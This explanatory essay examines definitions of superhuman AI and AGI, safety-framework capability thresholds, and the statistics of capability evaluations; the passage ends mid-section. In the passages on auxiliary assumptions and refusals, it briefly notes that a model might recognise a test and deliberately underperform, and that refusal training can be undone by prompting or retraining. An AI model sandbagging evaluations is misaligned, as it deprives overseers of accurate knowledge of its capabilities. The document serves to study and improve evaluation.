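# Defining superhuman AI by outcomes or by mechanisms, and which definitions can be tested

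## What does it mean to define superhuman AI by outcomes or by mechanisms?

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that performs better than people, either at one task or across many. Two related terms are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system at least as capable as a person at most mental tasks, and superintelligence, which means a system far beyond that. None of the three has an agreed definition, and much of the disagreement is about what a definition should describe. An outcome-based definition describes a capability by what the system brings about, either in the world or on set tasks. A mechanism-based definition describes it by competences or properties inside the system, such as memory, reasoning or the ability to learn, which supposedly produce its behaviour. Either type also needs a comparator, which is the person, team or organisation that a system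 must beat to count as superhuman.

The choice of definition affects what people say about current systems. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, declared that the AGI era had begun, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who helped bring the term AGI into use, disagreed, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). DeepMind defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, while OpenAI's definition is based on economically valuable work. Legg added that Astra did not, in his view, meet even OpenAI's standard, so he and Brockman disagreed about the evidence as well as the definition.

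### Four kinds of measure

"Outcome" and "mechanism" are broad headings, and the measures under them call for different evidence.

Effect measures and task measures are both outcome-based. An effect measure tracks changes in the world, such as in profit, growth, employment or the pace of research. One example is the number of translators a country employs before and after firms adopt translation software. A task measure records success on specified tasks under test conditions, such as the share of unseen mathematics problems a system solves within an hour.

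Some proposals fall between effect measures and task measures. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested an "employment test", which measures progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can acceptably perform. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) classes it among definitions built on economic value. Counting the jobs that machines actually hold would make the test an effect measure. Giving machines trial work and grading it would make it a task measure, and the two counts could differ widely.

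A competence measure is a mechanism-based measure, a score meant to show how much of an underlying ability a system has. For example, an evaluator might give a system fifty facts on Monday, test it on Tuesday, and report the result as a score for long-term memory. The same quiz could serve as a task measure if the evaluator reported only that the system recalled forty of the fifty facts. Saying that its long-term memory is good is a further claim about something inside the system that should also show up on other tasks. That claim depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

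Training measures are quantities that describe a model's training. The usual ones are the number of computing operations used and the pretraining loss, which is the model's average error at predicting text during the first and largest stage of training. These measures are proxies for ability, though people often group them with mechanisms because they concern the machine rather than its effects. A count of operations doesn't show what the finished system can do or how it reaches its answers, and two models with the same count can differ in their data, design and later training.

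Such a count is useful because more compute has so far gone together with more capable models, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The Forum also explains that this correlation can fail because better algorithms can produce a high-risk system with less compute than expected. A fixed threshold may therefore miss small models with harmful abilities and overwhelm evaluators with large models that have none. The Forum advises using compute at most as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look.

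### From Turing to "Levels of AGI"

The preference for outcomes is older than the field of AI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" but declined to define its terms. He thought it absurd to settle the question by how people commonly use the words, since that would amount to an opinion poll. He called the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players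 correctly after five minutes.

Turing did not require anyone to understand the mechanism. He wanted to admit machines built largely by experiment, whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked. He also conceded that a machine might fail the game because it did something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did succeed. The game is therefore a sufficient test but not a definition, because a machine that fails it might still think.

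Fifteen years later the mathematician Irving John Good offered a definition. His "ultraintelligent machine", as quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument depends on the word "all". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". A machine that beat people at everything except designing machines would not start one. Good also guessed at the mechanism. In the abstract of the same paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought a theory adapted from work on groups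 of brain cells would partly explain its behaviour. He left this guess out of the definition, so a machine built on other principles would still qualify.

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every area, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community, even though they can do things that no individual can. He argues that they are not intellects and that in many fields they perform worse than one person. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom's definition is only partly about outcomes, because "smarter" and "intellect" both refer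 to what produces the results.

Bostrom estimated a date for superhuman AI by asking when computers would match the brain's processing power, which he put at between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. The higher figure came from multiplying the number of neurons by their connections, firing rate and bits per signal, and the lower from scaling up a calculation about the retina. He knew that software would also be needed. He used processing power much as people use training compute today, as a measurable proxy for an ability nobody can yet measure.

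Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues made the preference for outcomes a rule in "Levels of AGI" (2023). They compared nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them, the first of which is "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes". They argue that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for its impact. A system therefore need not be conscious, or understand anything in a human way, to count as AGI. They allow in a footnote that research into the internal workings of models might one day make measures of process practical.

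Another of the six principles, "Focus on Potential, not Deployment", sets the paper apart from effect measures. A demonstration that a system can do the required tasks should be enough, because law, ethics or public resistance may keep a capable system out of use. What remains is a scheme of task measures with two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, so that fluent writers of English, and not all adults, form the comparison for writing English. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Above "No AI" the performance levels run as follows:

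| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of people |

A system can reach a high level on a narrow set of tasks but only a low level of general ability. The paper rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman at its single task, and rated the chatbots of 2023 as only "Emerging" AGI because they reached higher levels on some tasks but not on most. It did not settle which tasks make up generality or what share of them a system must pass, and it proposed no benchmark. Testers can show that a system falls short of a level by finding things that people can typically do and the system cannot. Showing that it has reached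 the level is harder, because they must run a broad and changing set of tasks and then judge that any failures they have not found are too unusual to matter.

The scheme leaves some room for mechanisms. Morris and colleagues count the ability to learn new skills as essential to generality, since no developer can prepare a system for every possible use. That is also the best reason to care about competences, because past successes are weak evidence about tasks that nobody has tried. They still define generality by outcomes, since they treat learning as another ability to test with tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that choosing which results to count, such as paid work over unpaid or mental tasks over physical ones, is a value judgement that the search for a workable measure tends to hide. But they also mention an argument for leaving human-like processes out of the definition. Whether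 a machine needs such processes to get human-like results is an empirical question, and a definition is a poor way to answer it.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A loose definition may be enough for a philosopher or a forecaster, but it is a bigger problem for AI companies, which have now written definitions of ability into rules for their own conduct. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards or pauses. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the policy requires some action. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and the protections each would need, and it committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, as the research centre GovAI explains in *Anthropic's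 RSP v3.0*. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, nine of which contained capability thresholds, according to the evaluation group METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Under one of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives people with basic technical training enough help, compared with the tools available in 2021, to create known threats. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before it deploys the model. At the higher "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards in place during development. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

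Companies could set thresholds for compute or estimated risk, meaning the probability and size of a harm, instead of capability. The Frontier Model Forum compares the three and regards capability as a compromise, closer to the harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk. The Forum also describes "outcome-based thresholds", but these outcomes are catastrophes that a developer wants to prevent, together with the scenarios that could lead to them, rather than achievements that would show how able a system is.

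A threshold works as a conditional promise that the developer will take a specified action if a model reaches a certain level. The promise binds only if someone can establish that the model has reached that level. If two competent evaluators can look at the same test results and disagree about whether it has, the developer can put off the safeguards without clearly breaking its word, and an outsider who alleges a breach cannot prove one. The threshold should also be set before the model is built, because some protections take a long time to prepare and a company that waits will be deciding what counts as dangerous while under pressure to release the model. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that vague concepts invite claims that nobody can refute. A threshold must therefore be falsifiable, meaning that some observation,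 specified in advance, would count against the claim that a model is still below it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly says that a developer's risk tiers must be "measurable".

Current policies only partly meet this demand. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for automated research that the company will treat as met if its models could fully replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. The first condition is about tasks, while the second is an effect measure. Anthropic also acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

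### One system under four measures

The measures can diverge widely. For example, a system could prove theorems that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades, but keep no memory between sessions. Few firms might have found a use for it, and it might have had little effect on growth or employment.

| Kind of measure | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Growth, employment, profit | Not superhuman |
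| Task | Proofs of long-open theorems | Superhuman at mathematics; unknown elsewhere |
| Competence | Strong reasoning, no lasting memory | Depends on how the scores combine |
| Training | Operations used, pretraining loss | Depends on where the line lies |

The effect verdict is the easiest to dismiss, because a high price, a legal obstacle or a shortage of paying customers for theorems would each leave the economy unchanged, however able the system was. The task verdict is firmer but covers only one task. If the proofs are correct, the system has done what every mathematician who tried had failed to do, and on the "Levels of AGI" scheme it is superhuman at that task, though its general level could still be low.

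When a definition is based on competences, the result depends on the rule chosen for combining scores. Suppose an evaluator scores five abilities out of 100, and the system gets full marks on four and zero for lasting memory. Its average is 80, which sounds close to complete, but it fails if the definition requires every ability, as DeepMind's wording does. The zero may also change. An engineer could have the system write notes to a file and read them at the start of each session, so that it behaves in some ways as if it remembered. Whether to count the notes is a question about elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, training and computing time to bring out a model's best performance.

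The classification based on training compute depends least on what the system does. If a rule sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and the developer used 5 × 10^25, the system falls below the threshold despite all the theorems it has proved. A model that used three times as many operations and proved nothing would be above it.

Under a safety policy, these verdicts affect what the developer must do. Suppose a company had promised to add new safeguards once AI raised economic growth by some amount. It would not have to add them for this system. If the trigger were instead the proof of a long-open theorem, the company would already have to add them. If the trigger were lasting memory, it might have to add them from the day the engineer added the file of notes.

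## What makes a capability threshold falsifiable?

A definition cannot be false, because it only sets how someone will use a phrase. Suppose a company decides to call a model "intrusion-capable" if it can take over a mock corporate network of a published design without human help. No experiment could prove that choice wrong. Critics can say that the definition is vague or that it picks out the wrong models, but those are objections to its usefulness.

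A safety framework usually depends on three claims that use the definition, and each can be false. The first is that a model is, or is not, over the threshold. Evaluators can investigate this by setting the model to work on the mock network. The second is that a model over the threshold would make serious attacks on real companies more likely. Success on the mock network does not establish this, because real networks have staff who notice intruders, and attackers may already have tools that work just as well. The third is that the company's safeguards, such as identity checks and account monitoring, keep the risk acceptably low. Evidence for this comes from people who try to get around them.

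A company can be right about one of these claims and wrong about the others. When it says that a model is safe because it is below the threshold, it also assumes that models below the threshold don't pose the risk. This doesn't follow from the claim that models above it do. A model that fails to take over the network alone might still greatly help a skilled attacker who does the hardest parts himself.

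### One success against many failures

Falsifiability comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who made it the mark of a scientific theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that a claim's form determines which observations could refute it. A single black swan refutes "all swans are white", though no number of white swans could prove it. One unicorn would prove "unicorns exist", but failing to find one in a particular place does not show that there are none elsewhere.

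"The model can take over the network" has the same form as the claim about unicorns. It means that some combination of prompts, tools and computing time would get the model to do it. One success proves this, and no finite run of failures refutes it, because a combination that nobody has tried might work. "The model cannot take over the network" is like the claim about swans: one success refutes it, and nothing proves it. A company that wants to reassure people usually claims inability. By Popper's standard that is to its credit, since it risks being wrong, but its evaluators will never finish confirming the claim. (A company that says only that it "cannot rule out" the capability has asserted neither.)

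Popper granted that a bare claim of existence can become testable when it comes with other claims. His example was element 72, hafnium, which chemists failed to find until Niels Bohr used his theory to predict several of its properties. The extra claims for a capability are limits on effort, cost and time. For example, a company might predict that three engineers with two weeks to prepare, using listed tools and no more than $2,000 of computing and 24 hours per attempt, will get fewer than ten takeovers in 100 attempts. A critic who thinks the model is capable within those limits must expect ten or more, so the 100 attempts will prove one of them wrong.

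*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on reasoning in language models, defines a model as capable of a task if its probability of success within a computing budget is above a stated cutoff. The cutoff separates steady ability from lucky guesses.

Spending limits make a claim testable by making it narrower. A model that fails with $2,000 per attempt may succeed for a government that spends $200,000. The limits should therefore match what whoever the policy is meant to guard against could spend, and the company has to revise them as computing gets cheaper.

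### What it takes to have a capability

Even the proof of ability by one success needs a qualification.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every word at random. With enough luck it could produce any text, including a working attack, yet few people would say that it is able to write one. Memorised answers raise a similar difficulty. They also describe a man who sorts Ming vases from forgeries perfectly, but only because he has already seen all of them with their labels, so his score is no evidence that he could judge a new vase.

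Real models have also achieved misleading test scores. Harding and Sharadin cite work on BERT, an earlier language model that scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from given premises. It relied largely on crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell when researchers wrote examples where those rules gave the wrong answer.

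Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it would reliably succeed if it tried. A model is "trying" when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, which requires no will or intention. Evaluators can check this by changing the input. If a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34, they can change 23 to 24, and separately replace the plus sign with the word "plus". A model that is really adding will change its answer for the new number but not for the new wording. Evaluators would choose such a check in advance, discard the outputs where the model was not trying, and measure reliability on the rest.

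This matters for safety tests because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Sixty refusals are no evidence that a model lacks the ability, because it never made an attempt. Harding and Sharadin argue that such training mostly changes how often a model tries to do something, not whether it would succeed. A well-chosen prompt or a little further training can often bring the behaviour back. They suggest that the amount of computing needed for that further training could measure how hard the capability is to elicit.

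The check has limits. It requires changes to the input that are irrelevant to the task, and in translation, for example, there are almost none. If a model tries on only a handful of prompts, evaluators also have little data for judging its reliability. How reliable a model must be depends on the capability. A 1% success rate would be poor for translation but could be alarming for attacks on banks.

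A system can also fail a test despite having the knowledge being tested. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows psychology's distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when prompted to show that knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in experiments they stared longer at objects floating without support than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. Firestone's interpretation is that babies know things fall, but drop their toys because they have poor motor control.

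Sometimes a subject still fails when the test is made fairer. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is better evidence of a missing capacity than a failure to speak could have been.

Evaluators of AI should likewise remove obstacles unrelated to the capability, such as an awkward answer format, before they count a failure. Harding and Sharadin add that a fair comparison between models may require different prompts for each, because the same prompt can hold one model back more than another. But someone can always propose another obstacle, so unless the policy limits elicitation, they can use the distinction between competence and performance to claim that a model has an ability however it performs.

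### What sixty failures show

Even within fixed limits, a run of failures leaves a range of possible success rates. Suppose evaluators make 60 attempts and none succeeds. If the true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

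A model that succeeds on 4.9 per cent of attempts would fail all 60 attempts one time in twenty. Statisticians approximate this success rate with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of attempts and here gives 5 per cent.

Multiplying the bound by the expected number of real attempts gives the number of successes it allows. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to estimate harmful outputs from deployed models. A bound of 4.9 per cent allows about 49 successes in 1,000 real attempts. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but 60 failures are not enough to exclude 49. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the bounds for larger tests of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, and 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest of the paper's eight test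 suites.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on success rate | Expected successes in 1,000 real attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 49 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 6 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1.4 |

For Kaur, a clean record can still be evidence, but its weight depends on how common harmful outputs would be if the model were dangerous. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, that result multiplies the odds favouring a harm rate of 0.5 per cent over one of 1 per cent by about 14. It multiplies the odds favouring a rate of 0.05 per cent over one of 0.1 per cent by only 1.3.

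All of these figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is often untrue. Suppose the 60 attempts consist of six templates with ten wordings each, and that results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. The usual correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. This leaves about 32 effective attempts and raises the bound to roughly 9 per cent, though Kaur warns that the correction is only approximate. If an expert makes 60 attempts and adjusts each one based on the last, they count together as one campaign. If that campaign fails, the upper bound on the success rate of such campaigns is 95 per cent.

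The calculation also assumes that the test attempts resemble real ones. Without a reason to think so, zero successes in the test put no limit on the success rate in use, because real users may concentrate on the cases the test left out. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that even if the attempts are alike, a test can miss failures because real use is so much larger. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, a test of 60 attempts has about a 94 per cent chance of producing no successes, while 1,000 real attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one.

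For tasks with several stages, the meaning of a record with no successes also depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four stages. Evaluators start an agent at each stage ten times, and all 40 attempts fail. The paper then calculates how many attempts at single stages the agent could make in real use while its chance of finishing the whole task stays at or below 1 per cent, with 97.5 per cent confidence. The limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps the stages it has completed.

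The gap arises because an agent that must start again after a failure needs four successes in a row, while an agent that keeps its progress can fail many times between successes. Both numbers depend on the agent being no more likely to pass a stage in real use than in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the test does not check it.

### Failed tests and auxiliary assumptions

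Evaluators never test a claim about a model in isolation, because they expect a capable model to succeed only if the instructions are clear, the software works and the scoring is correct. When the model fails, any of these auxiliary assumptions may be at fault, a difficulty that philosophers call the Duhem–Quine problem. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that a single wrong answer may come from ambiguous wording, an unstable output or an error in how the software extracts the answer. Harding and Sharadin mention a coding test on which GPT-4 seemed to get worse after an update because the scoring mishandled a superficial change in how the model formatted its code. A model might also recognise the test and deliberately perform below its ability.

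Popper allowed scientists to save a theory by changing an auxiliary assumption, as long as the change led to new predictions that could fail. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet must be, and the search led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Popper contrasted these astronomers with Marxists who, in his view, blamed counter-revolutionaries for the survival of capitalism without predicting anything new.

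The same standard applies to capability tests. An evaluator who blames a failure on a broken tool should predict that the model will succeed once the tool is fixed, and then rerun the test. If the evaluator says only that the test did not show the model's real ability, no result could disprove the claim. Likewise, developers who explain away a success by saying that the model memorised the answers should predict that it will fail on new problems of the same kind, which they can check.

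Evaluators can also test some auxiliary assumptions in advance. Kaur recommends a positive control: running the same procedure on a reference model that definitely has the capability. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models but only 10 per cent of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If the campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of both, a failure doesn't change the odds. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

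A procedure can work as intended and still measure the wrong thing, which is the problem of construct validity. According to Harding and Sharadin, it counts in a test's favour if its tasks look like reasonable examples of the ability, and if its scores are similar to those on other tests of the same ability but differ from those on tests of different abilities. If results on the mock network merely follow how well each model handles long instructions, the test may be measuring that instead. The test conditions should also resemble the setting that matters for the decision. A mock network with no defenders may be a fair test of attacks on neglected small businesses but a poor test of attacks on banks.

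### Does undecidability make testing futile?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues mathematically that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in all cases, including a procedure that an agent runs on itself. Majumdar defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, the probability of encountering each one, a measure of performance and a resource budget, and then applies Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no single procedure can read the code of every program and always determine correctly whether it has that property.

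The result rules out a single method that is right about every possible agent, but evaluators can still reach a correct answer about a particular one. Similarly, programmers can prove that many individual programs halt, although no general method can decide this for every program. The theorem also allows tests with a stated chance of error, like the calculations for 60 attempts. Finally, Rice's theorem concerns programs with no limit on their running time. If a threshold instead gives the agent 24 hours for each of 100 listed tasks, evaluators can run them all and count the successes.

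Majumdar also argues that no finite sample of tasks can settle, for every possible distribution of tasks, whether an agent meets the definition. The proof mixes a task the agent fails into tasks it passes, and a sample might miss the failed task. But the agent falls short of the definition only if the failed task's share exceeds the failure rate that the definition tolerates. If the tolerated rate is 5 per cent and the failed task's share is above it, 60 random tasks will include that task more than 95 per cent of the time. Agents very close to the cutoff remain hard to classify, as in any measurement. Majumdar argues more convincingly that a claim of AGI is incomplete until someone has specified the tasks, their probabilities, the measure and the budget.

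### A six-part check

A safety threshold needs those details and a few more. The table lists six things a policy should state before anyone runs the test, using the mock network as an example.

| Part | What the policy should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | The quantity that evaluators measure | Share of attempts in which the model takes over the network |
| Comparator | The person, team or organisation that sets the standard | Professional security testers, who succeed in 10% of attempts under the same limits |
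| Cutoff | The value that counts as crossing, and how to treat uncertainty | 10%; the model is below the line only if its 95% upper bound is under 10% |
| Procedure | Tasks, elicitation limits and scoring | 60 independent attempts, $2,000 and 24 hours each, with a positive control; refusals do not count as attempts |
| Date | When the test takes place and when the result expires | Before release, then every six months |
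| Who decides | The person or body that rules on the result | A named outside evaluator |

The date matters because users keep finding better prompts and tools after a release, so a model below the threshold in January may be above it by July. A prediction with no date also can't be refuted, since its author can always ask for more time. The policy has to name a decision-maker because evaluators can dispute any observation. They can run another test to settle the dispute, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Popper's point that people can dispute that test in the same way, and so on without end.

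How a policy treats uncertainty can matter as much as the cutoff. Under the rule in the table, a model could succeed once in 60 attempts and still count as below the line, but two successes would put it over. If the policy instead treated the model as below the line until evaluators were 95 per cent confident that its success rate was above 10 per cent, it would take 11 successes. A model that took over the network five times would therefore need the extra safeguards under the first rule but not the second.

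## Can economic effects show that AI has become superhuman?

A test on a mock network shows what a model does under conditions an evaluator chose. Economic data provide another kind of evidence, because they record what happens when firms and workers use AI for their own purposes. Several well-known definitions of advanced AI therefore refer to work, growth or profit. But most of these describe what AI could do if people used it, so they don't strictly measure its economic effects.

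### Definitions by work, growth and profit

OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to workers or to the value of what they produce. Suppose 70 people earn 20 each and 30 people earn 80 each, and AI outperforms only the first group. That group makes up 70 per cent of the workers but earns only 37 per cent of the pay. The charter also doesn't specify whether "humans" means typical workers or the best ones. Fortune (2025) restated OpenAI's public definition as performing "cognitive tasks" as well as a person or better, which leaves out physical work and requires AI only to match humans.

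A system could also meet the charter's definition by outperforming workers without replacing any of them, because the definition describes an ability and uses economic value only to weight the tasks. Benchmarks such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which grade AI on samples of paid work, come closer to testing that ability than any growth figure does.

Definitions of transformative AI refer to growth more directly. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), his colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated that world economic growth rose from about 0.1 to 1 per cent a year during the Industrial Revolution, and so defined transformative AI as software that causes a similar tenfold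 acceleration. Starting from growth of 2 to 3 per cent, that means 20 to 30 per cent a year. But Cotra assumed that people would use the software everywhere it was profitable, so actual growth could stay lower even if the software met her definition.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers when labour would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to carry out every occupation "better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Labour could meet that definition in a country where everyone still had a job, so an employment survey could fail to detect it.

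### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

A definition of AGI also had legal force for several years. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, describes a contract clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. He quotes a December 2024 report by the news site The Information, which said that under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, AGI required systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

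The test made commercial sense because it protected Microsoft's rights until OpenAI's technology could give the early investors their full return. It is a weak measure of ability because it does not compare the system with people. A narrow program with enough paying customers could pass. The reported wording also sets no period for earning the money, so a model that could bring in $10 billion a year would pass if it stayed on sale for ten years, but not if a better model replaced it after one. And because the test concerns the *ability* to generate profits, OpenAI could have argued that a system met it before earning the money.

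The contract changed twice in six months. Until October 2025, as Fortune reported, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. The announcement also reduced what depended on the panel's decision:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Continue until the panel verifies AGI | Continue through 2030, up to a total cap |
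| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

In February 2026 the two companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in effect, and The Decoder, a technology news site, also reported that it had been removed. The same month, OpenAI published new principles that put less weight on AGI than the charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

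By the time OpenAI released Astra in September, a declaration of AGI no longer had these contractual consequences. Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Press accounts of the company's position differed. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that OpenAI thought Astra probably marked the onset of AGI, while *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reported that the company was not officially calling the model AGI.

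If the October terms had still applied, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft would have had a financial reason to contest it.

### Applying the six-part check

None of the four definitions specifies everything that a safety threshold needs.

| Part | OpenAI's charter | Reported profit test | Transformative AI (Cotra) | Full automation (Grace and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
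| Variable | Valuable work at which AI does better | Profit that systems could generate | Growth of the world economy, if people use AI wherever it pays | Occupations that machines could carry out |
| Comparator | "Humans", otherwise unspecified | None | Growth before the acceleration | Human workers |
| Cutoff | "Most" | About $100 billion | Tenfold acceleration | All occupations |
| Procedure | None | None made public | None for separating AI from other causes | None |
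| Date | None | None made public | None | None |
| Who decides | Nobody named | OpenAI; from October 2025, a panel had to verify | Nobody named | Nobody named |

The cutoffs for profit and growth apply to hypothetical quantities, which makes them less precise than they look. Accountants can measure what a company earned last year, and statisticians can measure how fast the economy grew, but neither can measure what would have happened if everyone had adopted a system wherever it was profitable.

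The obvious fix is to count only actual profits, growth or jobs. The definitions would then measure effects and be much easier to check, but this introduces other problems.

### Slow adoption

Useful technologies can take decades to change an economy. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David studied the spread of electric power. In 1900, about twenty years after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. The large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after manufacturers had redesigned their buildings and working methods around small motors. Anyone judging electricity by its economic effects in 1900 would have concluded that it was unimportant.

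AI has met similar obstacles. Franzen reports that Brockman told reporters people had been "very painstakingly" building connections between models and office software. Brockman expected Astra to need fewer of them because it can operate a computer through the screen, as a person does. Profit can take even longer. When the $100 billion test became public, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder.

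Safety measures add to the delay. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to do more testing and limited its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. A model that a company keeps to itself may have almost no effect on the wider economy, and companies have most reason to hold back the models that seem most dangerous. The only early effect could be faster AI research inside the company, which national statistics do not record.

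### Separating AI from other causes

Employment or growth may change for reasons other than AI. Suppose hiring falls by 12 per cent in occupations where AI can do much of the work, and by 9 per cent in occupations where it can do very little. A weak economy might explain the 9 per cent fall common to both groups. AI might explain the remaining 3 percentage points, but so might anything else that affected the first group more, such as high interest rates that led software companies to cut back.

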